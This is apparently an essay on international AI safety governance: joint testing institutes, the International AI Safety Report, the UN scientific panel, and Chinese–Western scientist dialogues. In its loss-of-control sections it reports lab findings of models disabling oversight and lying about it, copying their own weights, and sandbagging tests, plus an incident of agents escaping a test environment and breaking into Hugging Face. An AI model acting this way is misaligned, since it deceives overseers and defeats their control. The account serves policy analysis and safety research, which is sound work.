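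Members do not have equal control over this work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the published roles of all ten members in the three joint tests. The institutes that led each test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In the test on agents, Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the lead institute ran them and graded the results with its own tools. The automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best placed to notice the errors had the least control over the graders.

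Money does not fully explain this division of labour, because there is also no record of Canada running a model in any of the three tests. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the records cannot show whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles. They recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a test.

### New names

Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. In June 2025 the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but the centre still tests models for risks involving cyberattacks and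 biological and chemical weapons.

The network changed its name at its San Diego meeting in late 2025. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops the word "safety" and describes only the technical work. A government that dislikes talk of AI safety can still want accurate measurements, so the change probably made it easier for the United States to stay.

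American participation weakened for a time. The United States attended the Vancouver meeting in July 2025 but took no part in that month's exercise on agents. It remained a member, and NIST's guidance became the main model for the network's own guidance. The testers thus kept using their methods after the political language that had first justified them faded.

### Harm already felt

Critics have continued to make the 2023 open letter's complaint about the summits. *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026) reports on a meeting of civil society groups and others held during the week of the New Delhi summit. For many participants, especially those from poorer countries and those who work with victims, AI safety was mainly about biased results, discrimination, misinformation and the loss of trust in institutions. They shared the AI ethics community's worry that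 frontier risks would distract officials from these harms. They wanted cooperation on these problems to start immediately, without waiting for agreement on what safety means.

Before Bletchley, the British government had said that existing international bodies and national laws were better suited to dealing with bias, misinformation and job losses, though it did not deny that these mattered. There is a practical case for this division. A court or an equality regulator can investigate a discriminatory hiring tool, but few public bodies had the staff or security clearance to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

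This reply works only if the other bodies do their part, and in many countries they cannot. Participants at the New Delhi meeting pointed out, for example, that some Pacific island states still lack data protection laws. The reply became weaker in 2025, when Britain ruled out work on bias at its institute. But the later summits gave frontier risk much less attention and still produced no enforceable protection against present harm. The problem critics identified seems to have come as much from the agreements being voluntary as from their subject.

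The joint tests suggest that there is no need to strictly separate harms that already affect people, such as privacy violations and online fraud, from rarer dangers. The institutes used much the same methods to test for both. Kenya's tasks added a local concern to an international test.

### The dispute over early access

The joint test in ten languages used models that were free to download, so no developer or government could stop it. Britain's institute tests unreleased models too, but companies provide these voluntarily. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that in September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. An American official said the request was meant to secure US systems first, and was also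 made "because they're American companies".

Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British institute and offered it only to a group of American organisations. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model. Earlier in the year, the US government had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

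Britain coordinated the network and had led joint tests, but this did not protect its access to a model that belonged to someone else. Its large budget made little difference, because the model was the resource it lacked. In the terms Adan and colleagues use for Kenya, Britain could design an evaluation but did not control what it needed to carry one out.

The administration withdrew the request on 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Two days later, Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) confirmed that it had lifted the block. Neither report explains why. The White House may have come to value a second set of expert testers after that summer's break-ins by AI models, which had also led its new task force to require companies to report security incidents. It may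 equally have finished its own checks or responded to British diplomacy. Developers may now share models early, but neither report mentions any requirement that they do so, or anything that would prevent the administration from making the same request again.

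## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

Governments need a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, but anyone can assess published research. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, governments commissioned a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI so that ministers who disagreed about policy could start from the same account of the evidence. The International AI Safety Report is an *evidence synthesis*, which collects and weighs existing research for decision-makers without seeking new agreement. In 2025, the United Nations created its own scientific panel.

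Both the report and the panel loosely follow the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Four months before the Bletchley summit, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a similar body, a Commission on Frontier AI, and cited comparable bodies for biodiversity and the ozone layer.

### How the climate panel writes a report

The United Nations set up the IPCC in 1988. Its members are governments, but scientists write its reports. The IPCC (2018) sets out six main steps in its procedural rules.

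1. *Outline.* Experts draft an outline, and governments decide whether to go ahead with the report and what it should cover.
2. *Nomination.* Governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's elected officers propose authors.
3. *Selection.* The officers choose among the nominees and other known experts. They look for a range of scientific views, a mix of regions, experience and gender, and normally at least two authors from developing countries.
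4. *Drafting.* The authors work mainly from peer-reviewed research. Where rival views have significant support, they must set out each view and the arguments for it.
5. *Review.* Outside experts normally have eight weeks to comment on the first draft. Governments and experts then have at least eight weeks for the second. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.
6. *Endorsement.* Governments approve the short Summary for Policymakers line by line. They accept the long chapters as a whole, without agreeing on every sentence.

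The International AI Safety Report also uses standard terms for uncertainty. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%. Separate terms describe how strong the evidence is and how much experts agree about it, so policymakers can tell whether a cautious statement reflects weak evidence or disagreement among experts.

Line-by-line approval gives governments a stake in the summary, but also a chance to weaken it. Rishi Bommasani writes that the scientists can veto changes that misstate the science. The written rules are less firm, providing that the leading authors "should be consulted" to keep the summary consistent with the chapters. They also allow changes to an accepted chapter to make it match the summary, so a negotiation over one line of the summary can affect the longer text.

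The benefit comes later, in climate negotiations, where governments are not supposed to reopen findings they have already approved. However, in January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC. Critics cited by Bommasani argue that seeking consensus leads scientists to favour outcomes they can estimate numerically and to play down extreme ones. This would be a serious fault in an assessment of AI, since experts disagree most about the extreme risks.

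### A faster procedure for AI

Yoshua Bengio has chaired the International AI Safety Report from the start. The British government provides part of the secretariat through its AI Security Institute and agreed that the scientists would be independent.

| Step | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Governments agree on the outline | The chair and writers decide, after consultation |
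| Authors | Officers select them, largely from nominees | A writing team works under the chair; governments nominate advisers |
| Review | Experts, then governments and experts; the IPCC publishes all comments | Subject experts, then government nominees, senior academics, companies and civil society groups |
| Uncertainty | Standard terms, some tied to probabilities | Mostly descriptions of what "some experts" and "others" think |
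| Final text | Governments approve the summary line by line | The chair and writers decide |
| Pace | Six main assessments in 37 years | About one edition a year, with shorter updates |

The first version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), appeared six months after Bletchley with contributions from 75 experts. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had 96 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD.

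More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists 29 nominating nations, the same as the year before but without the United States. The US nominee for the 2025 edition was a Commerce Department official, but in 2026 the US government declined to support the report. The frequent phrase "over 30 countries and international organisations" is accurate only because it includes the EU, the UN and the OECD.

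The American withdrawal could not stop publication, because no government has to approve the text. Nominees comment on the draft, and the writers use their comments "where appropriate" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). This independence also makes the report easy for governments to ignore. Each edition carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the governments that supported it.

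Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft also review drafts, and OpenAI joined them for the 2026 edition. They know the technology well and have an interest in how the writers describe its dangers but, like the governments, they have no vote.

### Sources and dissent

The writers may use work that has not been peer reviewed. According to Bommasani, they judge a source by its originality, its impact, and how openly its authors discuss their methods, earlier research, limitations and opposing views. A stricter rule would exclude much of the newest evidence, including tests that companies publish themselves. But a synthesis cannot be more reliable than the studies in it, and Navaie's small pilot study, described earlier, found no independent replication for any of ten alignment papers.

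In the 2025 edition, the experts state that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The 2024 version ended with a separate section called "Differing views", but the two full editions describe disputes only in the main text, usually without saying who holds each view or how many do. A reader learns that some experts think a catastrophe is plausible, but not whether this means a tenth of them or half. Publishing the reviewers' comments, as the IPCC does, would help.

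The speed of AI progress is a greater difficulty. Writing on the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before the report was published the next month, OpenAI released test results for a new model, o3. Bengio added a note explaining that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, himself included, had recently thought out of reach. He warned readers that AI had improved since the experts wrote their risk assessments.

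The team then began to publish shorter updates to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the second followed in November. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the updates were meant to give decision-makers timely information before the next full edition.

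A yearly report goes out of date because AI agents improve substantially within a year. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of task an AI agent can complete has doubled every seven months since 2019. At that rate, agents can complete tasks about 3.3 times as long after a year (2 to the power 12/7). If the doubling time is four months, they can complete tasks eight times as long.

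### Loss of control, edition by edition

The 2024 report devoted three pages to loss of control. It described this as a risk that could emerge as AI advanced and said that its likelihood "is debated among researchers". It attributed such disputes to differing expectations about what society would do to limit the risk, how well those measures would work, and how fast AI would improve.

The 2025 edition had a longer section of about ten pages. In his late note, Bengio listed loss of control among the risks to which o3's results were relevant, but he added that nobody yet had evidence to confirm or rule out a major new danger.

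The International AI Safety Report 2026 covered many more experiments than earlier editions. It defined loss of control narrowly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. It argued that this would require a system with the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and an environment that gave it the opportunity.

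Most of the new evidence concerned what models are able to do. In one laboratory study, models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" switched off a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements about it when questioned. A model also copied files to a new server after researchers had presented them as its own code and weights. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on ability tests after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. Testers also found that leading models could sometimes recognise when they were being tested, which makes good behaviour during testing less reassuring.

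These findings came alongside clear failures. Agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. When they behaved in worrying ways, they usually made basic mistakes or researchers caught them.

The International AI Safety Report illustrates how a harmful tendency could arise unintentionally with the example of an AI agent trained to collect a coin in a game. During training, the coin was always in the same place. When researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old location. It could still get through the game well, but it had learned the wrong goal. The experiment shows that this can happen in a small system, but not that a much larger model would acquire a dangerous goal or resist correction.

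Opportunity depends on what people allow a system to do. An agent that can create new cloud computers has opportunities that a customer service chatbot lacks. Governments and companies can influence this part of the problem most directly, by limiting access and permissions.

The International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, and that the evidence could not yet show whether the behaviour seen in laboratories would develop into such a risk. Some experts still considered human extinction plausible, while others dismissed it. Two years of work had divided the question into parts that researchers could study, but had not settled the disagreement.

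Part of the conclusion soon needed revision. In February the International AI Safety Report had treated long autonomous operation as beyond current systems and oversight evasion as largely a laboratory finding. In July OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The incident would meet the 2026 definition of loss of control only if stopping the agents had been impossible or extremely costly, but it showed that agents could get past real barriers as well as simulated ones.

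### Who should form a consensus?

Bommasani distinguishes three kinds of work that connect science to policy. Researchers *generate* evidence when they run experiments or study how people use AI. They *synthesise* it when they gather and assess what others have found. They *form a consensus* when they work through disagreements and reach general agreement based on the evidence.

He considers the Safety Report the best synthesis available and thinks it should remain a synthesis, since producing it already takes more than a hundred people many months. He helped write all three editions, so he is partly judging his own work. His main claim is that nobody has established a process for the third task in AI policy.

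A regulator might want an agreed answer to questions on which experts still differ. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most powerful models to test them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", but experts have not agreed which methods those are. Lawmakers also use the amount of computing power needed to train a model to decide whether a rule covers it. Some researchers support this, others call it a poor guide to risk, and others would combine it with different measures. An official drafting a rule has to choose one of these positions, even if a synthesis reports all three.

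Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, to take on the task. It drew more than 16,000 people in person in 2024 and over 25,000 submissions in 2025. He suggests three trials:

- a standing working group that meets during the year and reports at the conference;
- a special track, for one year, for papers that survey experts' views or reconcile conflicting results;
- debates on disputed questions, with surveys of the community before and after the conference.

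One objection is that AI researchers disagree too much. Some expect AI to replace all human labour by 2027, while others see an important but normal technology. Bommasani replies that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely at first, and that people with opposing forecasts can agree on how to measure something. His example is measuring the danger of releasing a model openly by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to what already exists.

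The example only partly supports him. OpenAI and Meta both measure added risk in their safety frameworks, but from different starting points, so they can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Researchers might settle on a common starting point, but they are much less likely to agree soon on the probability of a catastrophe.

The second objection is that AI companies help fund NeurIPS, and their employees attend in large numbers and hold posts in its leadership. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in paper reviews. But it resolves those conflicts by assigning a different reviewer, and it cannot replace its funders so easily. It could at least publish survey results separately for company staff and academics, so readers could see whether the two groups differed.

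Some researchers would also object that the conference should not deal with policy. Bommasani answers that peer review already shapes what the field regards as established, and that NeurIPS has often widened its scope. A more serious weakness is that his trials give governments no role, although he attributes the IPCC's standing partly to their involvement. NeurIPS could probably produce an agreement that researchers respected, but governments would have less reason to treat it as their own.

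### The UN panel

Bommasani wrote before the UN panel existed and set it aside in a footnote, because its function was unclear and President Trump's remarks at the UN in September 2025 had put its role in doubt. The General Assembly had passed the founding resolution that August. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) explains that the resolution created both the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence, and governments discuss policy at the Dialogue.

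The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American diplomats argued that the UN should not govern AI. The 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations (2026). Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. Members serve as individuals, so two Americans take part despite their government's opposition. The panel also has two Chinese members.

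The panel published its first findings in July, in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The members describe their mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", a phrase the IPCC also uses. The founding resolution excludes military AI from that mandate. The report represents a "broad consensus" of the members, none of whom has to endorse every point. Governments did not approve the text.

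The UN panel's subject matter is much wider than the Safety Report's, and includes jobs, human rights, children's safety and the thousands of languages that AI systems handle badly. Machine translation into Tigrinya, for example, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. This breadth fits advice from Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis, summarised in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). They wanted several complementary reports, and thought a UN panel should cover benefits as well as risks so that more countries would engage.

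The Safety Report had already narrowed its scope in February, partly to complement the new panel. Its 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI and drops the sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Roytburg and Miller complained that the 2025 edition neglected bias. Their criticism of that edition was weak, but it fits the 2026 edition. The Safety Report has moved closer to the concerns of the AI safety community, while the UN panel has brought those concerns and the AI ethics community's into one document.

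### How far the two assessments agree

The panel's language on loss of control is stronger than the Safety Report's. The panel writes that the risk "grows significantly" as AI systems gain more freedom to act, and that existing oversight cannot manage it adequately. It also describes deception by AI models as "increasingly observed in practice", whereas Bengio and colleagues had found only rudimentary forms in particular laboratory settings.

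Newer evidence does not explain this difference. The paragraph on loss of control cites no study, and the source for the passage on deception is a survey from 2024. The panel is also not an independent check on the Safety Report, because at least five of the panel's 40 members, including Bengio, had worked on earlier editions of the report as writers or advisers, and the panel cites it repeatedly. The two assessments largely reflect the same research and the judgement of some of the same people.

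The UN panel's treatment of jobs shows what a second synthesis can get wrong. The panel cites a fall of about 15% in the relative employment of young American workers in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data that show almost no effect. It takes the contrast as evidence that the same technology has different results under different institutions. Bengio and colleagues had cited national studies from both countries that found no effect on overall employment, alongside other research that found a decline among young workers. The contrast may therefore reflect which workers were studied more than which country they worked in. Elsewhere the panel is more cautious, and lists the labour market among the areas where it cannot draw confident conclusions.

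### The Global Dialogue

Representatives of 170 countries met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue. The UN had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. The agenda covered the opportunities of AI, unequal access to it, safety, and human rights.

At the launch of the panel's report the week before, Secretary-General António Guterres had told governments "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026). He added, "We can no longer say we did not know." The panel's members are not allowed to prescribe policy, but Guterres could use their findings to call for it.

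The scientists presented their report in Geneva but had no formal way to feed its findings into the governments' discussions. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, led the work on safety with Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora. In Finlay's *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), the two write that scientists and diplomats are working separately. They want a formal channel between the two groups before the next session, and a fund like the IPCC's to help poorer participants attend. Fudan University says that session will be in New York in May 2027.

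### Has any policy followed?

The IPCC's assessments accompanied the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, and parties to the UN climate treaty can formally ask the IPCC for technical papers. The AI assessments have no comparable treaty body to receive them. So far there is little sign that any government has adopted a particular rule because of one.

The summits that followed the Safety Report's two editions are evidence against it having had a large effect. The 2025 edition came out shortly before the Paris summit, where leaders mentioned severe risks only in passing. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition that praised capability thresholds and "if-then" safety commitments, but the text from his government's summit later that month mentioned security only in general terms.

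The Safety Report could more plausibly have influenced California's SB 53. Bommasani was a lead writer of the expert report that preceded the law, so at least one person brought knowledge of the Safety Report into the process. But the law's central requirement, a published framework with thresholds, already existed in company policies. Crediting the Safety Report would require finding a clause that the drafters took from it or changed because of it.

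The Safety Report's most visible influence is on other experts. The UN panel adopted its idea of an "evidence dilemma", in which officials may act too late if they wait for proof and may choose the wrong measures if they act early. Shared language of this kind can affect later decisions, but it isn't binding.

Finlay and Bogantes Zamora's own proposals are consistent with this. They want the UN to develop a common safety baseline from existing frameworks, and they list the OECD's principles, a G7 code of conduct, the Seoul commitments, UNESCO's recommendation and technical standards. Their only request about the panel is that its evidence reach the negotiators in time for the talks in New York.

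## Dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists

At the Global Dialogue in Geneva, diplomats spoke for their governments. In a *track-two dialogue*, experts from different states hold unofficial talks that they hope will inform official ones. They speak only for themselves, so they can explore ideas that their governments have not accepted. Since October 2023, Chinese and Western scientists have held five such meetings on the dangers of AI. At the second, they cited a precedent from the Cold War, when scientists and governments worked together to avert a nuclear catastrophe.

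### Pugwash and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to discuss the threat of nuclear weapons. About thirty came to the first conference in 1957, in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, credits the Pugwash conferences with influencing several treaties, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

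The idea behind that treaty is that two rivals may both be safer if they leave their cities undefended. Suppose each has 1,000 missiles, and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the victim's. The remaining 100 could still devastate the attacker, so neither side has a reason to strike first. If one side builds a defence that can stop 100 missiles, it may think it could survive the retaliation for a surprise attack. The other side then has to build more missiles, and in a crisis it may fire them before it loses them. The treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defended sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site.

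Adler (1992), in *The Emergence of Cooperation*, traces the idea to an American rather than international epistemic community. Its members included physicists, economists and strategists, many of whom had done military research at places such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the RAND Corporation. Some also advised the government directly. Jerome Wiesner, for example, joined the president's science advisory committee after directing the staff of a study that convinced him that nobody could protect the American people in a nuclear war.

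In Adler's account, the experts first worked out the theory. The US government then chose it as the basis for negotiations, and from there it spread to the Soviet Union and into the treaty. Adler also found that the community was made up of factions that shared some views and opposed the same rivals. This is encouraging for the AI safety network, which also has many factions. But the decisive step was the government's choice, which a conference of scientists cannot make on a government's behalf.

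Scholars disagree about how much the experts mattered. Structural realists, who explain international politics by the distribution of power, argue that the superpowers cooperated because both were heavily armed and gained from avoiding an expensive arms race. Others emphasise the Americans who protested against missile defences in the late 1960s and helped put arms control on the agenda. Adler replies that these accounts do not explain why the superpowers came to think of cooperation as arms control.

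In 1967 Premier Alexei Kosygin rejected the American argument against missile defences, but five years later his government signed a treaty based on it. The experts may have persuaded the Soviet leaders. But the US Senate had also narrowly let an American defence system go ahead in 1969, which gave those leaders a reason to negotiate limits. The experts probably shaped the form of the agreement, while much of the Soviet motive for signing it came from the prospect of an American system.

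### Five dialogues, 2023 to 2026

Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, just before the Bletchley summit. Yao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

The Safe AI Forum supports the series. It worked with the Berggruen Institute in Venice, with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory in Shanghai, and with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in London. The organisers write in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* that the forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, but they do not name its funders there.

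| Meeting | Main danger | What the signatories wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of frontier AI | Coordinated action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic and existential risks | Red lines for AI development |
| Venice, September 2024 | Loss of control and malicious use | An international body, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
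| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive people and escape control | Required safety tests, red lines that outsiders can verify, systems designed to be safe |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological attacks by non-state groups using AI | Legally binding thresholds, testing before release, stronger defences |

The signatories in Beijing would prohibit developers from building AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

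In Venice they worked out how a government might enforce such limits.

1. Experts agree on a red line, such as a ban on systems that replicate themselves.
2. They set an early-warning threshold below it. A model might reach this threshold if it could copy itself with some human help.
3. A model below the threshold needs only limited testing.
4. For a model above it, the developer submits a *safety case*, a documented argument that the design makes harm improbable. The state could require independent experts to approve the case before further training or release.
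5. Monitoring continues after release, and automatic checks can shut the model down if someone uses it outside the conditions it was designed for.

The Venice signatories wrote that their plan built on voluntary commitments such as responsible scaling policies. Prominent Chinese scientists thus signed a text that drew on an idea from American evaluators and companies. The signatories also changed the idea in an important way. Under their plan, a developer would have to convince a public authority and would no longer be the only judge of its own model.

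The international body the signatories proposed would ensure that states adopted minimum measures, including a register of advanced models. Later, states might deny market access to those that ignored the standards. To make the arrangement credible, the signatories wanted research on how countries could check each other's claims, through audits, software records or mechanisms built into AI chips. They also proposed that funding for safety and verification research eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development.

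In Shanghai the scientists declared that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Seven months later, the International AI Safety Report was more cautious about such behaviour. Bengio signed the Shanghai statement and chaired the report, so the difference probably comes more from the type of document than from disagreement between experts. A short statement is meant to prompt action, while an evidence synthesis has to describe each experiment's weaknesses.

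The London signatories focused on criminals and terrorists. Tsinghua AIR (2026), the institute that Zhang founded, published the full statement in Chinese and English. The signatories predicted that groups with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a model's release, and to write them into a "legal compact". Trusted defenders would get early access to the model so they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them. To guard against biological attacks, they recommended mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and oversight tiers similar to biosafety levels.

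The Venice dialogue produced the boldest plan for international institutions. At the later London dialogue, the signatories mostly asked leading countries to build their own testing capacity and share information. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility, but mentioned loss of control only briefly, near the end of their statement. This narrower approach was probably easier for both governments to accept, because terrorists using AI threaten both countries, while a limit on advanced AI would mainly restrain their own companies.

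In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which was close to what the Beijing signatories had wanted to rule out. No international body existed that could decide whether a developer had crossed a red line or what the consequences should be.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore became a broker between the two groups. In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met there to agree on research priorities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the process. A committee of eight wrote a draft based on the International AI Safety Report and earlier research agendas. All the participants could comment in writing and in person, and the writers revised the text over several rounds until it expressed "broad consensus".

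Six of the eight committee members had signed at least one IDAIS statement. The draft therefore came largely from people who had already reached some agreement, although a much larger group then commented on it. Unlike the organisers at Asilomar in 2017, the committee did not announce what share of participants had to support each point. It avoided a common source of dispute by defining terms such as "control" and "alignment" only for the document, without claiming its definitions were better than others.

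The consensus divides technical safety research into three areas, which biological weapons can illustrate:

- *risk assessment*, such as measuring how much a model helps a novice plan an attack;
- *development*, such as removing dangerous material from the training data;
- *control*, such as monitoring a model in use and intervening when someone asks for help with a weapon.

The participants excluded research on AI policy. They argued that rivals can share some safety work without giving up much, as Boeing and Airbus do with information about aviation safety, because an accident anywhere harms everyone. Rivals can also agree on a research agenda because, as with the Puerto Rico letter of 2015, it does not oblige anyone to stop their work. An American company and a Chinese laboratory can both endorse better tests without agreeing on who should run them or what happens to a model that fails.

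Some research is hard to share. A test of whether a model can break into a power station gives attackers useful information, and its results reveal how advanced a country's models are. Research on verification is also closely tied to policy, because chips that can prove a state is honouring a commitment are useful only if a state makes one.

A second meeting, in May 2026, produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The document added a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough. A companion report set out ten principles for managing AI agents, including human oversight and the ability to interrupt an agent. Staff from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei contributed alongside people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Staff from British, Japanese and South Korean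 government institutes also contributed, but nobody from a US federal agency did.

The new edition describes itself as "not a policy document", but its contributors wrote that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. They also wrote that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. If they are right, the participants agreed most easily about research, which was not the main obstacle.

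### Signs of uptake in China

Some signatories of the IDAIS statements could bring the ideas into Chinese institutions. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Two of the Shanghai signatories worked at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked research body. The scientists presented both the Beijing and Shanghai statements to senior officials and company executives, and officials in Beijing reportedly "expressed enthusiasm". This is the organisers' own account, and expressing enthusiasm does not commit officials to act.

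Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, and two months later the company joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. By December 2025, it still had not published the framework it had promised. ByteDance's head of research also signed the red lines, but ByteDance did not make the Seoul commitments.

Other Chinese organisations have written frameworks for frontier risks. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website, describes two. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI call for testing models for extreme risks before release. The framework from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, has a separate tier for advanced systems trained with roughly 10^26 computing operations, close to the threshold in California's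 SB 53. The similar thresholds are weak evidence of shared reasoning, since few companies have models of that size and regulators everywhere want to single them out.

The personal connections are stronger evidence of influence. Shanghai AI Laboratory co-hosted the 2025 dialogue, and Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, signed its statement. But the influence could have gone in either direction, because people who already wanted a framework had good reason to host a dialogue about one.

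Carnegie Endowment (2025) also describes a mix of domestic and international influences on the China AI Safety and Development Association. It traces the association to policy entrepreneurs who spent years positioning themselves for it, and to a small group of scientists who became concerned about AI safety in the late 2010s, before IDAIS existed. International forums such as the Bletchley summit then brought leading Chinese experts into the discussion, while domestic priorities influenced what they built.

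China's leaders also have their own advisers. *Special Edition*, a newsletter on AI safety in China, reports that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that July about loss of control through self-improving AI systems. Zheng is not on the published lists of signatories for the first four dialogues. If a Chinese policy reflects the same worry, it could have come from Zheng's briefing, IDAIS or elsewhere.

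By 2026 President Xi Jinping had voiced the concern himself. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes his call in July to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI campaigns for an international halt to dangerous AI development, so it has an interest in finding China willing to cooperate, but it is quoting Xi directly here.

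In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post "Trump on superintelligence". The scientists in Beijing had given a similar warning two and a half years earlier, but the essay could also draw on Xi's speech and the Hugging Face break-in. A draft, a citation or an interview with an editor could show whether the dialogues influenced it.

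The London meeting's influence is easier to trace. Three months later, the China AI Safety and Development Association held a closed-door discussion of frontier AI and critical infrastructure, which the London signatories had made a priority. I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) lists the Tsinghua institute whose dean is Yao among the co-hosts. The timing, the subject and the connection to Yao all suggest a link between the two events. But new models had become so good at finding software flaws that officials in any country might have chosen the subject that summer.

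### Official talks and Western policy

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to launch new talks on AI safety. That month US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. In September Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides agreed to keep talking and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. AI was also on the agenda when Chinese President Xi Jinping visited the White House that month, according to *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

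These plans resemble the scientists' proposals. The Venice signatories had asked for incident reporting, and in April those in London had urged both states to recognise the common threat from non-state groups. But governments have long tried to keep dangerous weapons from terrorists and did not need scientists to suggest it. The break-ins by AI models also gave them another reason to exchange warnings. To credit the dialogues, a historian would want evidence that a government took the experts' proposal into the negotiations, which Adler had for the ABM Treaty.

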